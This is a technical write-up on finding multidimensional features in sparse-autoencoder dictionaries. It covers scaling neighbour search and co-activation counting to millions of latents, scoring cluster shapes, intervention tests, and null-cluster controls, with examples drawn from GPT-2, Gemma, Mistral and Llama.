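Comparisons between published dictionaries can overstate stability. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, the collection for the Gemma 2 models, used the same random seed. Two dictionaries of the same shape may therefore be similar partly because they started from the same weights.

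Co-activation clusters have seemed to return in only a few cases. In one, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that separates phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". They found a similar cluster in a dictionary with a lower L0 for the same layer, and another in layer 18. All three dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, so these matches are weaker evidence than matches across three independent training runs would be.

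*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal autoencoders, which were designed to give stable dictionaries, appeared stable because the runs shared starting weights.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have clustered several independently trained dictionaries and counted which clusters return. The closest evidence is informal and comes from GPT-2, where researchers have found a days-of-the-week cluster in layers 0, 5 and 7 using three different clustering methods. This suggests that some concepts form clusters in more than one dictionary. But days of the week are the example researchers usually look for, and nobody has reported how often a typical cluster returns.

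A direct test could work as follows:

1. Train at least five dictionaries on the same layer with different seeds. Shuffle the training data as well, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept its order fixed.
2. Cluster each dictionary with the same settings. Repeat this with new random starts and, for co-activation graphs, resampled documents, to learn how much the clusters change within one dictionary.
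3. Run the same held-out text through every dictionary and reconstruct the activations from each cluster.
4. For each cluster, find the best counterpart in every other dictionary, using the principal angles between their main dimensions, the tokens on which they fire, and the regression between their reconstructed points.
5. Repeat step 4 with null clusters, which are random groups of latents with the same sizes and similar firing rates. Picking the best of 1,000 counterparts raises every score, so the null clusters must get the same choice.
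6. Report the share of clusters that beat the null clusters, separately for each range of cluster sizes.

Lim and colleagues' study suggests a stricter control for cosine graphs. They applied one random rotation to all the second dictionary's decoder directions. This keeps every cosine within that dictionary, and so would keep every cosine-based cluster, but it removes any correspondence with the first dictionary. In their test of single latents, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7 after the rotation.

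Five dictionaries would be enough to distinguish clusters that nearly always return from those that rarely do, but not to estimate any one cluster's return rate precisely. If a cluster returned in all four of the other dictionaries, the 95% lower bound on its true return rate would be 47%. If it returned in all 20 of 20 others, the bound would be 86%, and if it returned in all 95 that Gerasimov and colleagues had for comparison, the bound would be 97%.

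## How can the search be run over millions of latents?

The full similarity matrix for n latents has n² entries, so it outgrows a computer's memory long before the dictionary does. At 4 bytes per number (float32), it takes 17 GB for 65,536 latents and 4 TB for a million. Memory may be why Engels and colleagues found spectral clustering hard to run on Mistral 7B's 65,536 latents. Their jobs had 64 GB each, but at 8 bytes per number, the default in many Python routines, the similarity matrix and a Laplacian of the same size take 69 GB together.

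The widest public dictionaries from 2025 and 2026 have about a million latents. McDougall and colleagues released them for four layers of each of the five Gemma 3 models, along with crosscoders of the same width, which reconstruct all four layers together. Other recent collections have narrower dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so the "millions" must be a total over many dictionaries. Pooling dictionaries can also produce a large set, such as the 1.6 million latents in the 96 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for GPT-2.

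### Exact neighbours in blocks

A neighbour graph needs only a tiny part of the matrix. With ten neighbours each, a million latents have 10 million edges, which take about 80 MB. A GPU can find them exactly without ever storing the rest:

1. Load all the decoder directions. A million directions in 4,096 dimensions take 16 GB.
2. Multiply a block of 1,000 directions by all the others, which gives a billion cosines and takes 4 GB.
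3. For each latent in the block, keep the k highest cosines and discard the rest.
4. Repeat with the next block.

Each cosine needs about 8,000 operations, so the whole search needs about 8 × 10¹⁵. *SweepANN* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark for this kind of scan, comparing 26,562 protein pockets with 500 million molecules, each represented by 768 numbers, and keeping the best 500,000 molecules for every pocket. The scan stored each number in 8 bits and still found 99.6% of the exact results. Four GPUs finished in about 61 seconds, excluding loading time, which is about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second on each GPU. The table applies this rate to latents in 4,096 dimensions.

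| Latents | Full matrix | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 17 GB | 4 × 10¹³ | under 1 second |
| 131,072 | 69 GB | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds |
| 1 million | 4 TB | 8 × 10¹⁵ | under 2 minutes |
| 10 million | 400 TB | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 3 hours |
| 100 million | 40,000 TB | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 11 days |

An exact scan can also use absolute cosine by taking absolute values before step 3. It can build a threshold graph by keeping every cosine of at least τ instead of the top k, although a low τ can leave too many edges to store.

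Removing dead latents first reduces the work and keeps dead near-duplicates out of the neighbour lists. If 30% of the latents are dead, removing them halves the number of pairs to compare. Michaud and colleagues found that many of the live latents with a dead near-duplicate fire on single digits or single letters, which are ordered sets and so might form a curve.

### When approximate search is worthwhile

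An approximate search compares each latent with only some of the others. Its recall is the share of a latent's true k nearest neighbours that it finds, averaged over the latents. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used collection of these methods. In its tests, building a neighbour graph for a million 96-dimensional vectors took 37 seconds with an approximate method and about as long with exact search on a GPU. In an older test, *ANN-Benchmarks* (2018), an approximate method with a recall of 0.99 was 2.5 times as fast as exact search on the same GPU.

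With a GPU, there is little reason to approximate the search at a million latents. Approximation becomes worthwhile at around ten million. Without a GPU, it is worthwhile earlier, because a processor that performs 10¹² operations per second would need over two hours for the exact search at a million.

An inverted-file index divides the latents into lists and searches only a few of them:

1. Run k-means on the decoder directions and put each latent in the list of its nearest centre.
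2. For each latent, find the p centres closest to it.
3. Compare the latent only with the members of those p lists.

If n latents are split evenly into C lists and each search covers p lists, each latent needs C + pn/C comparisons. For a million latents, 4,000 lists and p = 16, that is 8,000 comparisons instead of a million. Real lists vary in size, which raises the average number of comparisons, and high recall can require a much larger p.

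An index speeds up the search less as the number of neighbours grows. With 10 million molecules split into 16,384 lists, Zhang and colleagues reached 99% recall for the 100 nearest by searching 512 lists, which was 16 times faster than searching them all. For the 100,000 nearest, they had to search 4,096 lists, which was only 3.7 times faster. A graph with a low τ can have thousands of edges per latent, so it gains less from an index than a graph with k = 10.

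An inverted-file index misses neighbours in lists it doesn't search. Near-duplicates almost always share a list, but adjacent days on the flat circle are 51 degrees apart and can easily land in different lists. The index is therefore most likely to miss rings with few latents, because their neighbours are farther apart.

HNSW, short for "hierarchical navigable small world", searches by following links:

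1. Insert the latents one at a time. Put all of them on the bottom level and a small random share on higher levels as well.
2. On each level, link the new latent to several close latents and keep some longer links.
3. To search, start on the top level and keep moving to the linked latent closest to the query. When no link leads closer, go down a level.
4. On the bottom level, keep a list of the best candidates so far and explore their links until the list stops improving.

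The graph of latents should be built by querying the HNSW index once for each latent and linking that latent to the neighbors returned. HNSW's own links are unsuitable because they include long links that let a search move between distant parts of the index, so taking connected components would join unrelated concepts. HNSW also tends to miss isolated latents, since a latent to which few others link can be hard to reach. Building the index for 50 million molecules took Zhang and colleagues two hours and 156 GiB of memory.

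NN-Descent builds the neighbour graph directly. Its central idea is that two points with a common neighbour are likely to be neighbours themselves (*SOLANET*, 2026). *SOLANET* runs the algorithm across many GPUs.

1. Give each latent k random neighbours.
2. For each latent, collect its current neighbours and the latents that list it as a neighbour.
3. Compare every pair in that collection. If one latent is closer to the other than the worst entry on the other's list, replace that entry.
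4. Repeat until few lists change.

This works well when similarity changes gradually, because each round leads to slightly closer latents. It can fail for a group that is nearly perpendicular to everything else. With k = 10, a latent takes part in up to about 400 comparisons per round. If those comparisons were random, ten rounds in a dictionary of a million latents would have at most about a 0.4% chance of comparing Monday with Tuesday. Latents for other words about time would probably lead the search to the days of the week, but the search could fail to connect the latents of a concept that has no similar concepts around it. An exact search finds such well-separated groups more easily than any others.

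GPU versions of NN-Descent run each round faster, but their recall can level off early. *Scalable Graph Indexing using GPUs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) compared the GPU version in Nvidia's cuVS library with a CPU version. The GPU version's recall rose more slowly per round, especially above 0.8. It samples fewer neighbours in each round because memory is limited, so it never compares some of the true neighbours. Li (2025), in *GRNND*, reports speedups of 2.4 to 51.7 times over existing GPU methods, but for a variant that prunes edges to make searching faster. As with HNSW, the pruned graph is a poor substitute for the plain neighbour graph.

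### What a missed neighbour does to a ring

On the flat circle of days with k = 2, the Monday and Tuesday latents are on each other's neighbour lists. The either-way graph loses the link between them only if both searches miss it, while the mutual graph loses it if either search does. A search that misses a true neighbour returns a more distant latent instead, and τ removes that edge. The table gives the chance that the ring loses at least two links and so splits.

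| Recall | Either-way graph, independent misses | Either graph, both searches always miss together | Mutual graph, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3% | 42% | 78% |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.99 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The middle column matters for inverted files, because if Monday and Tuesday are in distant lists, the search from each is likely to miss the other. A search with a recall of 0.9 could still split about one such ring in seven.

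Raising k adds no spare links to this ring, because only adjacent days pass the threshold. It's more useful to request 50 neighbours from the index and keep the best two, since a true neighbour then only has to be among the index's first 50 candidates. A densely tiled curve has many spare links, so most missed neighbours wouldn't break it.

Recall can be measured by finding the exact neighbours of 10,000 random latents and checking how many of them the approximate search returns. For a million latents, this takes about a second, or 1% of the time for a full exact search. Average recall can hide important failures, so it's worth computing recall separately for edges above τ and for a few known groups, such as the days of the week. Published recall figures may not apply to decoder directions, because the benchmarks used molecules, images and text passages.

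### Counting joint firings

Building a co-activation graph requires running text through the model and the dictionary's encoder, which usually takes far more compute than counting the co-activations. Engels and colleagues took about 60 hours on one GPU to store Mistral 7B's activations for a billion tokens, so 100 million tokens would take about six hours. Encoding those 100 million tokens with a million-latent dictionary would add about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 100 times as many as the exact search for cosine neighbours.

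The counting takes less compute because few latents are active on each token. If 64 are active, they form 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 pairs, so 100 million tokens contain about 2 × 10¹¹ joint firings. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of L0. Gemma 3 dictionaries with an L0 of 10 have about 45 pairs per token, and those with an L0 of 150 have about 11,000.

Mathematically, the counts are a sparse matrix product. Let B have a row for each token and a column for each latent, with a 1 where the latent is active. Then BᵀB contains the number of joint firings for every pair, and its diagonal contains the number of times each latent fires. Sparse routines skip the zeros, but the result could still have up to 2 × 10¹¹ entries and take over 2 TB. A computer can avoid storing it by finishing one latent at a time:

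1. Store the active latents for each token and the tokens for each latent. Each set of lists takes 26 GB for 100 million tokens.
2. Take one latent, go through its tokens, and add 1 to a counter for every other latent active on each.
3. Convert the counts to affinities and keep the strongest edges.
4. Reset the counters and take the next latent.

The counters take 4 MB for a million latents and the counts are exact, so the approximate methods below are needed only if the lists don't fit on the available disks.

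Even exact counts contain little information about most pairs of latents. Clarke and colleagues used about 2 million tokens of text, and around 30 latents were active on each token in their wider GPT-2 dictionaries. That gives roughly 900 million joint firings, but a dictionary of 49,152 latents has 1.2 billion pairs, so the average pair fired together less than once.

A sparse co-occurrence count leaves out pairs of latents that never fire together, so it omits the mutually exclusive latents that Bhalla and colleagues expect in a shattered curve. A researcher can recover some of these pairs by listing pairs of common latents that would be expected to fire together at least eight times by chance. In 100 million tokens, this requires both latents to fire about once per 3,500 tokens. The average latent in a million-latent dictionary with an L0 of 50 fires only once per 20,000 tokens, so exclusion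 is undetectable for most pairs.

### Chance meetings between rare latents

Wide dictionaries contain many rare latents. Michaud and colleagues' measurements imply that even in a dictionary with 16,000 latents, the 10,000th most frequent latent fires about 30 times less often than the 100th.

Suppose two independent latents each fire once per 100,000 tokens. In 100 million tokens, each fires 1,000 times, and the expected number of joint firings is 10⁸ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 0.01. A single joint firing is 100 times the expected number and has about a 1% probability of happening by chance. That might count as evidence for one pair chosen in advance, but 100,000 such latents form 5 billion pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs would reach each minimum number of joint firings if all the latents were independent.

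| Minimum number of joint firings | Pairs that pass by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million |
| 2 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 830 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.004 |

A minimum of five co-occurrences removes nearly all of these false edges. It also removes real pairs that co-occur fewer than five times, so the search loses concepts that rarely appear in the text, and only using more text can recover them.

With this much text, a Jaccard threshold of 0.1 would be stricter than the minimum count, because two latents that fire 1,000 times each would need 182 joint firings to reach it. The threshold is less effective at excluding chance overlaps in a small sample. In 2 million tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens fires about twice, and if two such latents fire together once by chance, their Jaccard similarity is 1/3, which is above the threshold.

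Since one repetitive document can supply many joint firings, it's safer to require them in at least five different documents than on five tokens.

The timing of the removal matters too. Some programs save memory by deleting pairs with a count of 1 after each batch of text. If a pair co-occurs once in every million tokens and each batch is a million tokens long, the program deletes it after every batch, even if it co-occurs 100 times in the full text.

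### MinHash and count-min sketches

MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity without counting joint firings. It assigns a random number to every token position and records, for each latent, the lowest number among the positions where that latent fires. The probability that two latents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity J. Repeating this with h sets of random numbers gives each latent a signature of h entries, and the share of entries that match between two latents' signatures estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/h).

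With h = 128, the signatures for a million latents take about 0.5 GB. In the hub-and-spoke cluster of days, each day has a Jaccard similarity of 1/7 with the hub, and the estimate of that similarity has a standard error of 0.03. At a threshold of 0.1, each day would lose its edge to the hub about 7% of the time.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons. The usual remedy is to cut each signature into bands and compare only latents that match on every entry of at least one band. With b bands of r entries, a pair passes with probability 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ:

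| Jaccard similarity | 32 bands of 4 | 64 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87% | practically 100% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 93% |
| 1/7 (a day and its hub) | 1% | 73% |

Bands of four would almost certainly lose the days cluster, even though MinHash estimates its similarities reasonably well. Near-duplicates would still pass easily. Shorter bands keep more of the weak edges but also pass more unrelated pairs to the full comparison. Latents that never fire together have a Jaccard similarity of zero, so no choice of bands can find them.

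A count-min sketch instead stores approximate joint counts in a fixed amount of memory. It has several rows of counters, and each row uses a different random function to assign every pair of latents to one of its counters. When two latents fire together, the program adds 1 to the pair's counter in each row. It estimates the pair's joint count as the lowest of those counters. Many pairs share a counter, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

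The excess is large for rare pairs. With four rows of a billion counters, which take 16 GB, 2 × 10¹¹ joint firings average about 200 per counter. A pair that never fired together could appear to have done so more than 100 times. Real counts are uneven, so many counters will hold less than the average, but the sketch is still suitable only for finding pairs that fire together thousands of times. False edges between rare latents can also merge clusters in the graph, so that a rare concept disappears into a larger group.

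### Finding connected components

Connected components are the easiest part to scale. An algorithm called union-find reads the edges one at a time:

1. Start with each latent as the root of its own group.
2. For each edge, follow the pointers from both latents to their roots.
3. If the roots differ, point one root to the other, which merges the groups.
4. Redirect the pointers along the way straight to the root, so that later lookups are short.

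The pointers take 4 MB for a million latents, and the running time is almost proportional to the number of edges. The result is exact for the given edges.

Processing the edges from strongest to weakest gives the components at every threshold in one pass. This is single-linkage clustering, which Engels and colleagues suggested as an improvement on their method. It also replaces Clarke and colleagues' binary search, because the program can stop just before a component exceeds 200 latents. Once the edges exist, sweeping τ takes almost no extra computation, so there is no need to choose one value in advance. However, the stored edges must include everything above the lowest τ in the sweep. If the neighbour search kept only each latent's top two neighbours (k = 2), the sweep cannot recover a link that ranked third.

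### Eigenvectors for spectral clustering

A million latents with ten neighbours each give a sparse matrix of at most 20 million entries, or about 160 MB. Standard methods for dense matrices would need the full 4 TB, so large searches use methods that only multiply the matrix by vectors.

The Lanczos method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix, and removes the part of the result that lies along the earlier vectors. It repeats this with each new vector. The resulting vectors define a much smaller matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the original. One multiplication takes little compute, but finding K eigenvectors takes at least K steps, often 2K or more, and each step has to compare the new vector with all the earlier ones.

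K is the real problem. If clusters are to average 25 latents, as in the GPT-2 search, K has to grow with the dictionary:

| Latents | K | Memory for the eigenvectors | Operations per round of k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 GB | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2,600 | 0.7 GB | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 million | 40,000 | 160 GB | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

At a million latents, three rounds of k-means take more computation than the exact search for neighbours. With 80,000 Lanczos steps, keeping the vectors orthogonal takes about another 10¹⁶ operations. Restarting Lanczos periodically saves memory but adds steps.

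Stopping early also changes the clusters, and it tends to blur small groups with more outside connections first. The smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian belong to large, well-separated groups and long rings. The small groups depend on later eigenvectors, where the method converges slowly because the eigenvalues are crowded together. Repeated eigenvalues are also a problem because, in exact arithmetic, Lanczos with a single starting vector finds only one eigenvector for each distinct eigenvalue. On a disconnected graph, it therefore misses all but one of the zero-eigenvalue vectors.

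LOBPCG handles repeated eigenvalues better because it improves a block of K vectors together. In each round, it measures how far each vector is from being an eigenvector, computes a correction from that error, and finds the best K combinations of the current vectors, the corrections and the previous changes. Finding them requires solving a dense 3K × 3K eigenproblem every round. That is quick for K = 100 and manageable for K = 1,000, but at K = 40,000 a single 3K × 3K matrix takes 58 GB.

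The Nyström method avoids most of the computation by sampling. It picks a set of landmark latents at random, computes eigenvectors for only those landmarks, and gives every other latent coordinates based on its affinities with them. With 5,000 landmarks for a million latents, storing those affinities takes 20 GB. But the sample has a 97% chance of including none of the seven day-of-the-week latents. In a sparse graph, the days would then get no useful coordinates because they would have no edges to any landmark. Even a ring of 100 year latents would have no landmark 61% of the time. Nyström is suited to broad groups such as code and English text, but it will miss most of the small clusters this search is meant to find.

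It's usually better to reduce the size of the problem before computing eigenvectors. Treating each connected component separately also saves memory, since the dense matrix for a component of 20,000 latents takes only 1.6 GB. If one component contains most of the dictionary, a researcher can divide it into perhaps 100 parts and cluster each one. Clustering within the parts can't rejoin latents that the first division separated. Long rings are the most likely to be split this way, because cutting them removes little edge weight.

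### Reconstructing and inspecting the clusters

Inspecting the clusters can take longer than finding them. If a million latents produced clusters at the same rate as Mistral's dictionary, there would be about 41,000 clusters. Plotting each cluster took up to 20 minutes in the Mistral search, so plotting all 41,000 would take up to 570 days on one machine.

Recording how strongly each latent fires in the lists from the co-activation count can remove most of that delay. The program can then reconstruct a cluster by reading only the tokens on which its latents fire, instead of running the autoencoder on the whole collection again. Seven latents of average frequency fire on at most 35,000 of 100 million tokens, so the reconstruction and PCA should take seconds. A person would still need over 340 hours to look at every plot for 30 seconds, so a search of this size needs an automatic score to choose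 which clusters to inspect.

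## How can a real feature be told from an artefact of the settings?

Any clustering of a dictionary returns candidates, and PCA can plot each one. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that simple-looking plots like these can mislead, because the directions of highest variance need not match the right explanation of the data. A researcher can test a candidate by scoring its shape, checking whether the model uses it, and comparing it with random groups of latents.

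### Scoring the shape

Engels and colleagues defined a score for each of the two ways in which a feature can be reducible. The separability index is

S(f) = min over rotations of I(a; b)

where a and b are the coordinates of the points after a rotation, and I is their mutual information. If S is near zero, some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent, and the cluster probably combines two separate features.

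The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here v is a direction and c is a shift. In a plane, the index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a straight line. A high value suggests a mixture, because many of the points then lie on a one-dimensional part of the distribution.

The computation works on flat projections of the reconstructed points:

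1. Project the points onto principal components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
2. For separability, centre and rescale the points, clip them to a 6 × 6 square and divide it into 40 × 40 cells. Estimate the mutual information from the share of points in each cell, repeat this for 1,000 rotation angles, and keep the lowest value.
3. For the mixture index, set ε to 0.1 and search for the fullest band by gradient descent.
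4. Average each index over the planes.

The table gives the values for some ideal shapes, with unlimited data and no grid.

| Points in the plane | S, in bits | M at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two perpendicular lines through zero, one used at a time | 1 | 0.53 |
| Seven equally common corners of a heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Even circle | Infinite | 0.22 |

A good candidate has a high S and a low M. The circle's S is finite in practice only because of the grid, so scores from different grids aren't comparable.

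The estimate of S also depends on how often the cluster fires. If 1,000 points from a round Gaussian cloud fall into these cells, most occupied cells contain only a few points, and chance patterns raise the estimate from 0 to roughly 0.7 bits. With 10,000 points, the estimate is about 0.1 bits. Engels and colleagues treat artificial features below 0.5 bits as probably separable, so a cluster could look irreducible just because it rarely fires.

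Scoring clusters in planes can also hide mixtures. Suppose seven perpendicular latents for dog breeds fire one at a time with equal strength. In the full space, a flat slice contains six of the seven points, so M is 0.86. In a plane, a line usually passes close to only two or three of them, so M is between 0.29 and 0.43, and the breeds can score the same as the heptagon of days. But in the full space, one stray latent that fires alone on 5% of the tokens would raise M to about 0.95, even if the rest of the cluster were a perfect circle.

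The Ising procedure keeps groups with only a few large principal components. This check is weaker than either index because two independent features also have two large components.

### How the GPT-2 clusters ranked

Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), and the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 tries, so the score clearly ranks rings highly. But they had already picked these three by eye because their points formed rings, so the ranking doesn't show how many high-scoring clusters are real features. Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some of those clusters.

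They also tried sorting the clusters by each index separately and scoring each cluster by the minimum of its two positions. Under this rule, the days ranked 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th. Someone who looked at the top 20 plots would miss the months under both rules, and someone who looked at the top 50 would find them only under the first. So the ranking rule affects which candidates a person sees, as τ and K do. It's safer to fix the rule in advance, or to inspect the top clusters under several rules and report all of them.

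Averaging over planes also affects the ranking. The circle of days is clearest in components 2 and 3, but the other planes make up three quarters of its score. Using only the best plane would raise the score of the days cluster, but also the scores of random clusters.

For concepts with a known order, checking that order is a stronger test than either index. Seven labels can go around a circle in 360 ways if direction doesn't matter, so the days of the week would be in calendar order by chance once in 360 cases, and the twelve months once in about 20 million. The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B pass this test, but most candidates have no known order.

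### Does the model use the plane?

A shape can be real without affecting what the model does. To test this for the days, Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B answers 31 correctly. The test had four steps:

1. Project the layer 8 activations for the day in the prompt onto the plane found by clustering, which is components 2 and 3 of the days cluster.
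2. Fit a linear probe that maps this plane to a circle with the seven days in order.
3. Move the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replace everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts.
4. Run the rest of the model and compare the logits of two answers. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

The result is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new day's answer, averaged over all changes of day. A negative number means the model now prefers the new answer. For comparison, Engels and colleagues fitted another probe to the first five principal components of the layer 8 activations on these prompts, without using the clusters, and then applied both probes to nearby layers.

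| Probe | Changing layer 8 | Changing layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted in the plane found by clustering | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Fitted to layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |

At −2.01, the new answer is typically about 7.5 times as probable as the original, compared with 13 times at −2.58. The plane found by clustering is therefore slightly worse at layer 8, but it works at layer 6, where the other probe has no effect. This is good evidence that the plane is not an artefact, because the clustering used neither these prompts nor the names of the days.

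Still, step 2 uses the day labels, and Engels and colleagues report no interventions with planes from random clusters. Such interventions would show how much of the effect comes from fitting the probe. The test also covers only one model and one wording of the prompt. It can't be repeated in GPT-2 because that model answers only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, about as many as guessing would.

In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one value of a concept to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence for the geometry of the concepts, but because they located the values with labelled prompts, it does not test whether a clustering method can find that geometry.

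### Random clusters in Gemma 2 9B

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups with the same sizes as the real clusters and put both through the same screen for triangular shapes. Thirteen real clusters and three random groups passed.

If both sets contained the same number of clusters and had the same chance of passing, a split at least this favourable to the real clusters would happen only about 1% of the time. The real clusters therefore seem to contain more of these shapes. But since three null clusters passed, around three of the 13 real ones may also have passed by chance.

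The main test used each point's mixture coordinates, which describe how close the point is to each corner of the shape. Levinson took the 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most and fitted linear models to predict their log-probabilities, one using the mixture coordinates and the others using one latent each. A cluster passed if the coordinates predicted held-out data significantly better than the best single latent did. Levinson ran the test once on points near the corners and once on points in the interior.

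The table shows the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates did better. An asterisk marks a pass.

| Cluster | Latents | Near corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| 512_229 | 22 | 1.00* | 0.58* |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00* |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.84* |
| 768_596 | 6 | 0.98* | 0.16 |
| The three null clusters | 17, 47 and 51 | 0.22 or less | 0.00 |

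Five of the 13 real clusters passed at least one version of the test, and no null cluster passed either version. The caption of the paper's results table is almost certainly wrong in saying that one null cluster passed on interior points. The table gives all three null clusters a p-value of 1.00 on those points, and the abstract, main text and conclusion all say that none passed.

Levinson calls this contrast the paper's central result, but three null clusters are too few to support it. If real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would be among the real ones 29% of the time. With nine null clusters and no passes among them, that figure would fall just below 5%. The null clusters were also at a disadvantage because they were larger than most of the real ones, and the best of 51 latents is harder to beat than the best of six.

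A tiled triangle can pass this test, although Levinson argues that passing rules out tiling because the coordinates of a tiled shape would add nothing to the best latent. Suppose three latents each fire at a different corner and never together, and a token's log-probability is −3, −2 and −1 at the three corners. The coordinates predict the log-probability with an R² of 1, while the best single latent reaches only 0.75. Because the three coordinates sum to 1, only two can vary independently, so the best pair of latents would be a fairer comparison.

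Levinson also steered the model by pushing its activations towards a chosen corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The eight real clusters with clear enough descriptions scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the three null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only cluster 768_596 beat the best null cluster. Even if steering worked equally well for all 11 clusters, a real one would score highest 73% of the time. Each cluster's score is the highest from nine combinations of method and strength, which inflates all the scores.

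### Why a large search needs null clusters and held-out text

A large enough search will turn up even rare coincidences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of tests.

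The paper recommends running the same analysis on systems that can't contain the claimed structure. With B such null results, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of nulls that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 nulls and 0.0099 with 100. This test can change the conclusion. For example, simple classifiers trained on the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than the same classifiers did on copies of BERT with random weights.

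In a search with 1,000 clusters, 50 would pass at p < 0.05 by chance. Trying four values of K could raise that to 200. Dividing the cutoff by 1,000 would solve the problem for a single setting, but each cluster would then need 19,999 nulls. Repeating the whole search with null clusters and comparing the best scores requires far fewer nulls.

Scoring clusters on held-out text removes a different error, the inflated score that comes from picking the best of many. If the scores of 1,000 clusters differ only by random noise, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and it will usually score closer to average on new text. Suvorikova and colleagues guard against this by selecting latents on half of the documents for each topic and measuring them on the other half. They also compared random halves of a neutral set of texts, where no real difference exists. Two of 20 such comparisons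 were significant at the 5% level, close to the one expected by chance.

Testing a cluster on new text can't replace comparing it with null clusters, because some artefacts come from the dictionary and not from the text sample. For example, three unrelated latents that fire one at a time will form a triangle in any text.

Running the clustering on a sparse autoencoder whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values would show how many candidates appear without learned directions. Random groups of trained latents can't show this, because training has already shaped them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested such autoencoders. When classifiers could use five latents, these autoencoders did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

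### A design with matched null clusters

Levinson matched the null clusters to the real ones only by size. A stricter design also matches how often the latents fire and how similar their directions are:

1. Split the documents at random. Use the first half to choose settings, build any co-activation graph and fit the PCA planes. Keep the second half for scoring.
2. Collect the clusters from every setting tried. Where several overlap by 0.8 or more, keep one.
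3. Sort the live latents into 20 bins by firing rate.
4. For each real cluster, build a null cluster by replacing every member with a random latent from the same bin.
5. Swap members of the null cluster for others in their bins, keeping each swap that brings the average cosine closer to the real cluster's, until the two differ by at most 0.02.
6. Score both clusters on the second half of the documents, using the same number of points for each.
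7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until every real cluster has 99 null clusters. Express each score as a number of standard deviations from the average of that cluster's 100 scores, and record the highest null score in each repeat.
8. Accept a real cluster if at most four of those 99 highest scores reach its own.

If no cluster were better than its nulls, this rule would accept at least one cluster only about 5% of the time. For 1,000 clusters, it requires 99,000 null reconstructions, which take about 55 hours at two seconds each.

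Matching the firing rate matters because the separability index rises when a cluster has few points. It also stops latents that fire on almost every token from making the two sets of clusters look different. Matching the cosine controls for the shared "intensity" axis. If that axis accounts for half of each day direction's squared length, the seven days have an average cosine of 0.42, while random latents average about zero. Without this step, a real cluster could score higher than its nulls just because its latents point in similar directions.

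A flat circle of the seven days has an average cosine of −1/6, the lowest possible for seven directions. Random latents will almost never reach it, so they can't be matched to the circle by average cosine. The average squared cosine, which is 0.42 for the circle, is a better target for such clusters.

Some null clusters will contain real features, because a group chosen for similar directions may turn out to be the months of the year. This makes the test stricter than it needs to be, so it's worth plotting the highest-scoring null clusters. It's also worth checking that the days of the week pass. If they fail, the test is too strict for other clusters' failures to mean much.

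Researchers need these controls when they claim that a particular cluster is a feature or report how many features a dictionary contains. They don't need them to browse plots for ideas, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work.
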